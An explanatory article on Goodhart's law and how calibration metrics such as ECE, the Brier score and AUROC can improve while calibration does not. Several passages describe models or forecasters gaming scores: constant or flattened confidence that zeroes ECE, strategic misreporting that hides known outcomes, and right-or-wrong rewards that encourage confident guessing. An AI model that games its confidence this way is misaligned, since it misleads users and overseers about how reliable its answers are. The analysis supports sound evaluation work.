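# When optimising a metric improves the score but not the property it measures

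## What it means for a metric to improve while the property does not

People who train machine-learning models can rarely measure the quality they want to improve directly. They can't check every answer a model will ever give, so they score a sample of answers, use the score as a proxy for that quality, and often train the model to raise it. This usually works, but sometimes the score rises while the quality stays the same or gets worse. This can happen even when the code has no bugs and nobody is cheating.

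The *property* is what one wants to improve, such as correct answers, or confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The *metric* is a number computed to stand for the property. The *training signal* is the reward or loss that training optimises, which may be the metric or only something related to it. An *artifact* is a feature of a metric's definition or estimation that lets the metric change while the property does not. *Decoupling* means that changes in the metric no longer correspond to changes in the property.

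A school can illustrate all five terms. The property is knowledge of mathematics, the metric is the average exam mark, and the training signal is the bonus the school pays teachers for higher marks. If the exam uses the same ten question types every year, that repetition is an artifact. Teachers who drill the ten types will raise the marks, and past some point the marks and the knowledge decouple.

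### Goodhart's law

The general observation comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, which Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes as troublesome to operate. That text reprints a paper that Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser to the Bank of England, wrote for the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to the original paper. Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control. McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in the monetary case because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If an authority restrains one measured kind of money, business can move into another kind, and the measured quantity no longer means what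 it did.

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people know is later and broader than the original. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, restated the law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Taken literally, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target is too strong. Many measures remain useful as targets, at least for a while, and it matters how they fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, as would happen if a basketball team drafted players on height alone (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old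 relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, such as wind speeds too high for an instrument to record properly. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes or bypasses the causal link between metric and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that if long answers tend to be good only because informative answers run long, selecting for length gives longer answers of the same quality. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the relation between metric and goal to collapse, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

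The ways a metric can diverge from the property it measures differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a metric equals the property plus independent noise, both with mean zero and the same variance. A model that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average on the property. In this case, called regressional Goodhart, the property still improves, but by half as much as the score. Anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

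In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Roughly, if very large discrepancies are not very rare, the highest scores will mostly come from them rather than from large amounts of the property.

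### Measures of confidence and consistency

Confidence is a good test case because we can calculate every quantity by hand. A model is *calibrated* if a share $c$ of the answers it gives with confidence $c$ are correct. For example, if it gives 100 answers with confidence 0.80, 80 of them are correct.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and computes, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes it,

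$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A single bin of 100 answers with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.70 gives an ECE of 0.10. The number of bins is a choice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used 15, while the rule in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* would give 11 for a thousand answers.

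The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 0.90 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The proof takes one line. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected cost is

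$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and only the first term depends on $c$, so the cost is lowest at $c = p$. Not every reasonable-looking score has this feature. Replace the square by the absolute difference and the expected cost becomes $p + c(1-2p)$. For a question with $p = 0.30$, stating the true 0.30 then costs 0.42 and stating 0 costs 0.30. A model trained on that score would learn to declare its answer certainly wrong, when it is right three times in ten.

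Calibration is only part of what a user wants from confidence. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence stated before and after a model reasons, separates calibration from failure prediction (also called discrimination), which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The common measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. With one right answer at 0.80 and two wrong ones at 0.60 and 0.80, AUROC is 0.75.

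"Consistency" can mean two things. One is agreement across repeated samples. If seven of ten attempts at a question end in the same answer, the agreement is 0.7. The other is *logical consistency*, which means that a model's probabilities on related questions obey the rules of probability. A model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 is logically inconsistent, because the two must sum to 1.

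Neither kind of consistency guarantees truth. All ten attempts can make the same mistake, and probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain sum to 1 even in a desert, where rain is much less likely than that. Some training methods therefore tie agreement to correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards agreement among a model's correct attempts and disagreement among its incorrect ones, whereas majority-vote training rewards whichever answer is most common.

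### A worked example

Consider a model that answers 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and states one of two confidence levels.

| | Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 0.95 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 500 | 0.50 | 150 | 350 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60. Each confidence level forms its own bin, so the ECE is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.20, which is 0.125. The model is overconfident on both groups, and much more so on the hard one.

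The average Brier score on an easy question is 0.90 × 0.0025 + 0.10 × 0.9025 = 0.0925. On a hard question it is 0.25, whether the answer is right or wrong. The mean of the two is 0.171.

AUROC compares each of the 600 right answers with each of the 400 wrong ones, which makes 240,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 450 × 350 = 157,500 of them, and the two tie in 75,000. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 195,000 / 240,000, or 0.81.

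Suppose the model keeps every answer and changes only its confidence, to 0.90 on easy questions and 0.30 on hard ones. ECE falls to zero, and the Brier score falls to 0.150, which is the $p(1-p)$ term that no choice of confidence can remove. AUROC stays at 0.81 because the ordering has not changed. This is a real improvement, because someone who sees a confidence of 0.30 on a hard question now knows that such answers are right about 30% of the time.

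### Three gaps

A metric's score can improve without any improvement in the property it measures. This gap can come from how the metric is defined, how it is estimated, or the incentive that the reward creates.

In a *definition gap*, behaviour that nobody wanted satisfies the metric as written. More data does not help, because the metric's exact value is already good. ECE has this gap because a model that stated 0.60 confidence on all 1,000 questions would also score zero, without showing which answers to doubt.

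An *estimation gap* is the difference between a metric's reported value and its true value. The model with confidence 0.90 on easy questions and 0.30 on hard ones has a true ECE of zero, but on a fresh sample of 500 easy and 500 hard questions it is unlikely to get exactly 450 and 150 right. ECE adds up absolute differences, so a surplus in one bin cannot cancel a shortfall in the other, and the expected measured ECE is about 0.014. A reported fall from 0.02 to 0.01 on a test of this size may therefore be due to chance.

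The error also shrinks slowly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) puts the expected ECE on $T$ outcomes at the order of $\sqrt{1/T}$ for a forecaster who always states 0.5 on events that happen half the time, so halving the expected ECE takes about four times as many questions. Binning adds another difficulty when confidence takes many values. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate $\Gamma$-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) describes ECE as not testable with finite samples because it requires binning.

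The *incentive gap* concerns the training signal. Even when the metric is sensible and accurately estimated, the behaviour that earns the most reward may not improve both the metric and the property. Suppose training gives the model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On a hard question, guessing earns 0.30 in expectation and abstaining earns 0. Over the 500 hard questions, guessing earns an expected 150 points and produces 350 wrong answers without penalty. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence either, so the model would earn the same if it stated 0.99 on every guess.

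*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that right-or-wrong rewards often degrade calibration and make models give incorrect answers more often. It adds a Brier term to the reward to correct this, as does *RL-ARC* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticises most benchmarks for giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. It also says that training on instructions and human feedback harms calibration even where accuracy improves. In these cases the metric measures accuracy correctly, but the developers also wanted calibration, which the reward left out.

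The three gaps call for different repairs (another metric, a better estimate, another reward), and one training run can suffer from all of them.

### Leaked questions and tampering

Leakage, or contamination, is one of two other causes of inflated scores that are easy to confuse with these gaps. It occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a polemic against the possibility of human-level machine intelligence, collects several cases. The clearest is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems reportedly scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it, after an audit found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions.

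The same audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, including tests that rejected correct programs. These flaws are a definition gap, unrelated to leakage, and can lower scores as well as raise them.

It is hard to say how much of a score comes from leakage. Leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro draws on code that was not public, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so the difference does not measure leakage alone.

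The other cause is tampering with the measuring process. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters the grades, which changes the recorded marks without anyone learning anything. They class this as a form of causal Goodhart, so the law in its broad sense covers it. However, the remedy is to secure the grader, just as the remedy for leakage is to write new questions. Neither remedy would help with the model that states 0.60 every time. Its ECE would still be close to zero on new questions of the same mix, even with a secure grader.

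## Choosing a calibration measure that uninformative confidence cannot satisfy

In the worked example, stating 0.60 for every answer reduces ECE to zero. The table compares this constant report with the original confidence and with the ideal report, in which each answer's confidence equals its group's true accuracy.

| Report | Easy | Hard | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.171 | 0.81 |
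| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Ideal | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The constant report ties with the ideal one on ECE and beats the original, but it ranks last on the Brier score and AUROC. (Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.) Ranking it last is fair for most uses. For example, someone with time to check 400 answers could use the original confidence to pick hard questions, and would expect to find 280 mistakes. With the constant report, they would have to pick at random and would expect to find 160.

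Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that a flat confidence equal to the accuracy gives an ECE of zero with any number of bins, so adding bins would not help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as the reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case degenerate and also reports both measures.

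### The part of the Brier score that ECE leaves out

Group the answers by stated confidence. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Within a group the average Brier score is $(c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$, by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Averaging over groups, and rewriting the second term around $\bar a$, gives

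$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

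All three reports describe the same answers, so they share an uncertainty of 0.24. The original has a reliability term of 0.021 and a resolution of 0.09, the ideal report has 0 and 0.09, and the constant report has 0 and 0. ECE is the reliability term with absolute values in place of squares. It doesn't measure resolution, so a model trained to minimise it can lose all its resolution without raising its ECE. The constant report removes 0.021 of miscalibration but loses 0.09 of resolution, so it is worse overall than the original even though its ECE is better.

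The Brier score thus reflects both calibration and discrimination, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes. Combining them in one score can hide useful discrimination. A model that stated 1.00 on easy questions and 0.80 on hard ones would have a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the constant report, although its AUROC would still be 0.81. Changing these values to 0.90 and 0.30 would make the model perfectly calibrated, whereas no relabelling can recover the information lost in the constant report. AUROC is therefore worth reporting alongside the Brier score.

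The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across models. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 has no resolution, yet it scores 0.0475, far better than the ideal report's 0.15. One can instead compare reports on the same set of answers, or use the skill score $1 - \text{Brier}/[\bar a(1-\bar a)]$. The skill score is zero for a constant report at the overall accuracy, 0.29 for the original report and 0.375 for the ideal one.

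### Is the constant report at fault?

A defender of ECE can reply that the constant forecaster really is calibrated, and that people are wrong to read a low ECE as a sign that the confidence is useful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* calls it well known that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy, and cites a 1983 paper.

The reply is right about what calibration means. A low ECE is evidence only that confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level on this mix of questions. The constant report's ECE depends heavily on that mix. If the next test has 200 easy questions and 800 hard ones, accuracy falls to 0.42 and the constant report's ECE rises to 0.18, while the ideal report's stays at zero.

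However, the reply is about how to read a score, and people also use scores as targets. Someone who keeps the version of a model with the lowest ECE will favour the constant report over the original, even if they understand the definition well. On finite samples, ECE can also rank a miscalibrated forecaster above a calibrated one. Better reading would not solve this problem, because the score is then wrong about calibration itself.

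### Lower ECE from higher accuracy

ECE can also fall when the model gets better at the task but states its confidence exactly as before. Suppose further training raises accuracy on the hard questions from 0.30 to 0.45, and the model still states 0.95 and 0.50. ECE drops from 0.125 to 0.05. The Brier score stays at 0.171, because at a confidence of 0.50 the penalty is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.76, since the two groups are now closer in accuracy, and the average confidence in wrong answers rises slightly, from 0.56 to 0.57.

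The extreme case is a model that states 0.95 confidence in every answer. If its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15, yet it still gives every wrong answer with confidence 0.95. The gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed in both cases, but this doesn't show that training taught the model anything about its own reliability. A report of improved calibration should therefore give accuracy before and after training, along with the average confidence in wrong answers.

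### Lower ECE from high temperatures

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

A model has the same accuracies as before, 0.90 on easy questions and 0.30 on hard ones, and states confidences of 0.99 and 0.95. Its ECE is 0.37. If each confidence is treated as a probability of right against wrong, temperature scaling with $T = 7$ changes the two values to 0.66 and 0.60. With ten bins of equal width, both values now fall into the same bin. Their average of 0.63 is close to the overall accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE falls to 0.03. Much of the drop comes from sharing a bin, since the ECE would be 0.27 if each value had its own. AUROC is 0.81 before and after. The Brier score improves from 0.37 to 0.23,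 still well above the 0.15 the model would get by stating its true accuracies.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares ways of getting a confidence score for answers to factual questions. The table gives some of its averages over five datasets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
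|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence in words | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Agreement in meaning among 20 sampled answers | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Thermometer (temperature scaling) | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| EliCal, with 1,000 correctness labels | 0.05 | 0.84 |

Thermometer's ECE is almost as low as that of EliCal, the method the paper proposes, but its AUROC is not far above chance. On ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset outside the training mix, Thermometer had an ECE of 0.01, the lowest for any method on any dataset, and an AUROC of 0.57. Ni and colleagues explain that the temperature methods used high temperatures, mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions and moved it towards the overall accuracy. Someone choosing by ECE alone would take Thermometer over sample agreement, even though sample agreement is much better for separating right answers from wrong ones.

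The flattening leaves the ordering roughly unchanged, so if AUROC is low, it is because the ordering was already poor, and it stays poor while the ECE improves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which picks its temperature by minimising ECE on 1,000 separate questions, therefore also reports AUROC, and says that temperature scaling cannot change it. This is exactly true when each answer has a single score that the scaling stretches or shrinks. With three or more options per question, it is only approximately true, because converting the scores into probabilities question by question can change how the questions rank by confidence.

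To improve the ordering, a method needs more information than one temperature can use. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several trained networks, can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones, and a single temperature cannot correct both errors. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) add a second constant that scales the disagreement between the networks. They fit both constants by log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, rather than by ECE, and report reducing the gap between AUROC and 1 by up to 40%.

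The temperature discussed above rescales confidence and is separate from the temperature used to sample answers. Raising the sampling temperature does not reliably lower ECE. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), ECE stayed between 0.11 and 0.15 as the sampling temperature varied from 0.2 to 2.0. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that calibration error often levelled off or got worse at higher temperatures.

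### Truthful calibration measures

A calibration measure is *truthful* if no forecaster can lower its expected value by reporting something other than the true probabilities. ECE is far from truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* gives an example with $T$ independent events, whose probabilities are drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster who knows each probability exactly.

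An honest forecaster's forecasts are almost surely all different. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, each forecast is in its own group, where the event rate is 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.60 then has a gap of 0.40 or 0.60, and no forecast can have a gap below 1/3. The ECE is the average gap, about 0.48 however many events there are. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has one large group, so their ECE is only sampling error, about 0.013 for 1,000 events. Even a forecaster who always says 0.51, which is miscalibrated, would have an ECE of about 0.015.

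In practice people use bins, which shrink the honest forecaster's penalty but do not remove the incentive to report a constant. Suppose the model gives the ideal report, and on one test gets 460 easy and 140 hard questions right. The gap in each bin is 0.02, so its ECE is 0.02. A constant forecast of 0.60 gets an ECE of zero on the same answers, because the surplus in one group cancels the shortfall in the other when they share a bin. Replacing all forecasts by their average never raises ECE, because it merges the bins, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The paper proves that, on any sample, the same replacement never raises the error under any calibration measure known before it.

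The paper's own measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* or ATB, uses a random boundary $q$, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For forecasts $r_t$ and outcomes $y_t$ it is

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

The measure splits the forecasts at $q$, sums the signed errors on each side, adds the squares of the two sums, and averages the result over $q$.

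ATB removes the incentive because it does not divide each bin's squared total error by the size of the bin, as the usual squared version of binned ECE does. For an honest forecaster, the expected square of a bin's total error is the variance of that total. Variances of independent errors add, so this is the sum of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over the bin's events. Summed over bins, the result is the same wherever the boundaries lie, so merging bins does not reduce it. With the division, every occupied bin adds roughly the same amount of sampling error, however few forecasts it holds, so a forecaster can reduce the total by putting every forecast in one bin. ATB's expected value is its value against the true probabilities, which is zero for honest reports, plus a term that the forecaster cannot influence.

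The proof needs independent outcomes. Ten questions about one passage, which a model may get right or wrong together, would break the assumption.

If the 1,000 questions in the running example come at random from a large pool that is half easy and half hard, the expected value of ATB is about 0.0135 for the original report, 0.00024 for the constant one and 0.00015 for the ideal one. Honest reporting does best, as the theorem requires, but by so little that the constant report could easily come out ahead on a single test. With more questions, the values for the constant and ideal reports both shrink to zero, by design. Theorists want a calibration measure to be *complete*, so that the error of a calibrated forecaster vanishes as the sample grows, and *sound*, so that the error of a miscalibrated one does not. The constant forecaster is calibrated, so its error must eventually vanish under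 every complete measure. A truthful measure removes the incentive to hide what one knows, but it can't show that a forecaster knew anything. Showing that requires the Brier score, which is truthful but not complete, or AUROC.

### Forecasts made one after another

A benchmark with fixed questions is a *batch*, in which all forecasts come before any outcome. A system that forecasts elections or prices learns each result before its next forecast, which makes calibration easier to fake and harder to measure truthfully.

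Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can be calibrated in the long run, even when an adversary who has seen all the earlier forecasts chooses each outcome. Roughly, the forecaster tracks its past error at each level of confidence and randomises its next forecast to keep those errors small. According to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), the expected total error over $T$ forecasts is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, so the average error shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) reports that later work has slightly improved the exponent of $2/3$ and has shown that no method can guarantee one below about 0.544. A long record of good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the events.

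A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can have a higher calibration error than one who lies. Haghtalab and colleagues use blocks of three events: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens and an event that always does. The honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads will typically miss 50 by about 4, which counts as calibration error. A strategic forecaster gives the same forecasts with one exception per block. After heads it says 0.5 for the impossible event, and after tails it says 0.5 for the certain one. Every block then has two forecasts of 0.5, one followed by a 1 and the other by a 0, so its ECE is zero. But in each block it has claimed to be unsure of an outcome it knew, and its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

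The proposed remedy is the *subsampled smooth calibration error*. The smooth calibration error replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the forecast, and takes the largest total error that any such weighting can produce. The subsampled version keeps each forecast with probability one half, computes the smooth error on those that remain, and averages the result over all possible draws. A correction now helps only if the draw keeps both the coin flip and the forecast meant to cancel it. If the draw keeps only the correction, the correction is itself an error. In the three-event example, these two effects balance exactly, so both forecasters have the same expected error. In general, the measure guarantees only that the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable, so lying may still reduce the expected error a little.

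Truthfulness can also conflict with the goal of making forecasts safe to act on. A measure is *decision-theoretic* if a low value guarantees that nobody who acts on the forecasts does much worse than they would have done with the best single constant forecast, chosen in hindsight. Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can be complete, decision-theoretic and truthful at once. Someone who takes an umbrella at 50% but leaves it at home at 49% can lose a lot from a tiny change in the forecast. A measure that protects them must therefore also change abruptly, which a strategic forecaster can exploit. U-calibration, an earlier decision-theoretic measure, also gives forecasters a reason to hedge by overstating their uncertainty. The conflict mostly goes away if a little noise affects the true probabilities, which seems realistic for most forecasting. Qiao and Zhao construct a measure for this case,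 *subsampled step calibration*, which takes the largest total error among forecasts up to any threshold and averages it over random subsets, as before.

Whether a sequential measure could be exactly truthful, as ATB is for batches, was an open question until August 2026, when *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) showed that no complete and sound sequential measure can be. Its simplest illustration has ten fair coin flips followed by ten events that are certain to happen. One time in 1,024, all ten flips come up tails, and an honest forecaster has ten forecasts of 0.5 that were all followed by 0. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 through the ten certain events, the record becomes perfectly calibrated, and a measure that favours calibrated records will reward this. The illustration assumes that the order of events does not affect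 the measure, but the full proof does not need that assumption. Two manuscripts by Dewasurendra independently reach related impossibility results.

Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from an ordinary calibration measure and adding a small squared-error term. Under these measures, the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows. For a long series of forecasts, the remaining reward for lying is probably too small for anyone to find or exploit.

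### Which measure to use

ECE can also hide a few very confident mistakes. One wrong answer in 1,000, given with confidence 0.9999, adds at most about 0.001 to ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the *calibrated size ratio*, which sums $1/(1-c)$ over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of answers. It equals 1 under perfect calibration, and that single mistake would add 10 to it. In the running example, the ratio is 1.7 for the original report but 1 for both the ideal and the constant one, so it too must be paired with a second measure. They use *confidence-weighted accuracy*, the share of all stated confidence that belongs to right answers. This is 0.60 for the constant report and 0.75 for the ideal one, but stating 1 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones would raise it to 0.90.

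For a fixed test set, the Brier score and AUROC on the same answers are a sensible minimum. Adding ECE or ATB shows how much of the Brier score comes from miscalibration. The sequential measures matter when a forecaster sees outcomes as it goes and can benefit from a good record.

| Measure | What it detects | What can still get a good score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Gaps between confidence and accuracy | Constant confidence at the overall accuracy; flattened confidence; a few very confident errors |
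| Brier score | Miscalibration and lost resolution together | Constant confidence when accuracy is very high |
| Brier skill score | Improvement over a constant report | A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions |
| AUROC | Whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones | Any overconfidence or underconfidence that keeps the order |
| Calibrated size ratio | Very confident errors | Constant confidence; overconfidence in one group offset by underconfidence in another |
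| Confidence-weighted accuracy | Whether confidence goes to right answers | Exaggerated confidence |
| ATB | Miscalibration in a batch, with no gain from misreporting | Constant confidence at the overall accuracy |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Miscalibration in a sequence, with limited gain from misreporting | A forecaster with no knowledge who corrects its past errors |
| Subsampled step calibration | Miscalibration that would harm people acting on the forecasts | The same forecaster; strategic reports when the true probabilities contain no noise |

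## Estimating calibration error without being misled by bins and sample size

Adding ECE to the Brier score and AUROC helps only if the reported ECE is close to the true one. The reported value can be too low because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel, or too high because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer samples in each bin, which makes the chance gaps larger.

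### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a model gives 500 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 80% are right, and 500 with confidence 0.8, of which 60% are right. Both confidence levels are off by 0.20, so the true ECE is 0.20. If a single bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the reported ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 would give the correct value of 0.20. AUROC is 0.38, worse than chance, because the more confident answers are less often right.

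Narrower bins help, but no fixed set of bins is safe in every case. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that the binned error never exceeds a model's true calibration error and can be far below it. For any set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's confidence is far too low half the time and far too high the other half, so the errors cancel. Real models are unlikely to behave this way. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, narrow bins hide little of the error.

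The effect on a real network was smaller but still large enough to matter. Kumar and colleagues took an image classifier that was right 64.3% of the time and recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities. On 25,000 fresh images, its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They used the root mean square of the gaps, but report the same pattern for ECE. Gaps due to chance also grow with the number of bins, so this rise alone doesn't prove cancellation.

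### Chance gaps that count as error

Take a bin of $n$ answers, each right with probability $p$, and a model that correctly states $p$. The share of right answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the expected gap in the bin is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc}-p| \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

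For a perfectly calibrated model whose $N$ answers fall evenly into $M$ bins, the expected ECE is about $0.8\sqrt{M/N}$ times the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in an answer. If the confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is $\pi/8$, or about 0.39, so with 1,000 answers and 15 bins the expected ECE is about 0.038. If the model instead gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, and each has a 50% chance of being right, all the answers fall into one bin and the expected ECE is only about 0.013.

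| Answers | Spread evenly, 15 bins | Spread evenly, 50 bins | Every confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.086 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.004 |

Both models are calibrated, so the whole difference in measured ECE is an artifact. A training method that made confidence values more similar could lower measured ECE by 0.025 on 1,000 answers without improving calibration. It could even lower measured ECE while making calibration worse, because a constant confidence that is slightly off still scores better than calibrated confidence that is spread out.

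Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured this bias for realistic confidences in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, so that they could calculate the true calibration error exactly, and then drew many artificial test sets from the curves. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. This makes sense because chance is about as likely to shrink a large real gap in a bin as to widen it, but can only make a bin with no real gap look worse. ECE is therefore least trustworthy for comparing models that are already well calibrated.

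The bias can change which recalibration method someone chooses. Roelofs and colleagues used fitted curves to judge which of three methods was best for each of the ten classifiers. The same method ranked best under the usual binned measure for only three of them.

Calibration tests on small samples also miss real errors. In a further simulation, a test needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 answers it could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can't show whether one well-calibrated model is slightly better calibrated than another.

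### Jumps after tiny changes of confidence

ECE can also change abruptly when confidence barely changes. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the events are certain to happen and half are certain not to. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 0.501 to the certain events and 0.499 to the impossible ones, the two forecasts form separate groups, and ECE jumps to 0.499. Yet the new forecasts are more useful, with AUROC rising from 0.5 to 1 and the Brier score improving slightly, from 0.25 to 0.249.

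With equal-width bins, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because only an even number puts a boundary at 0.5. When Chidambaram and colleagues varied the number of bins from 1 to 100, the binned ECE of nearly constant forecasts like these kept jumping between about 0 and about 0.5.

Ordinary bin boundaries cause smaller jumps in ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.65, and the other half have confidence 0.79 and accuracy 0.89. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups share a bin and ECE is zero. Raising the second group's confidence to 0.81 brings it closer to that group's accuracy but moves those answers into the next bin, and ECE rises to 0.09.

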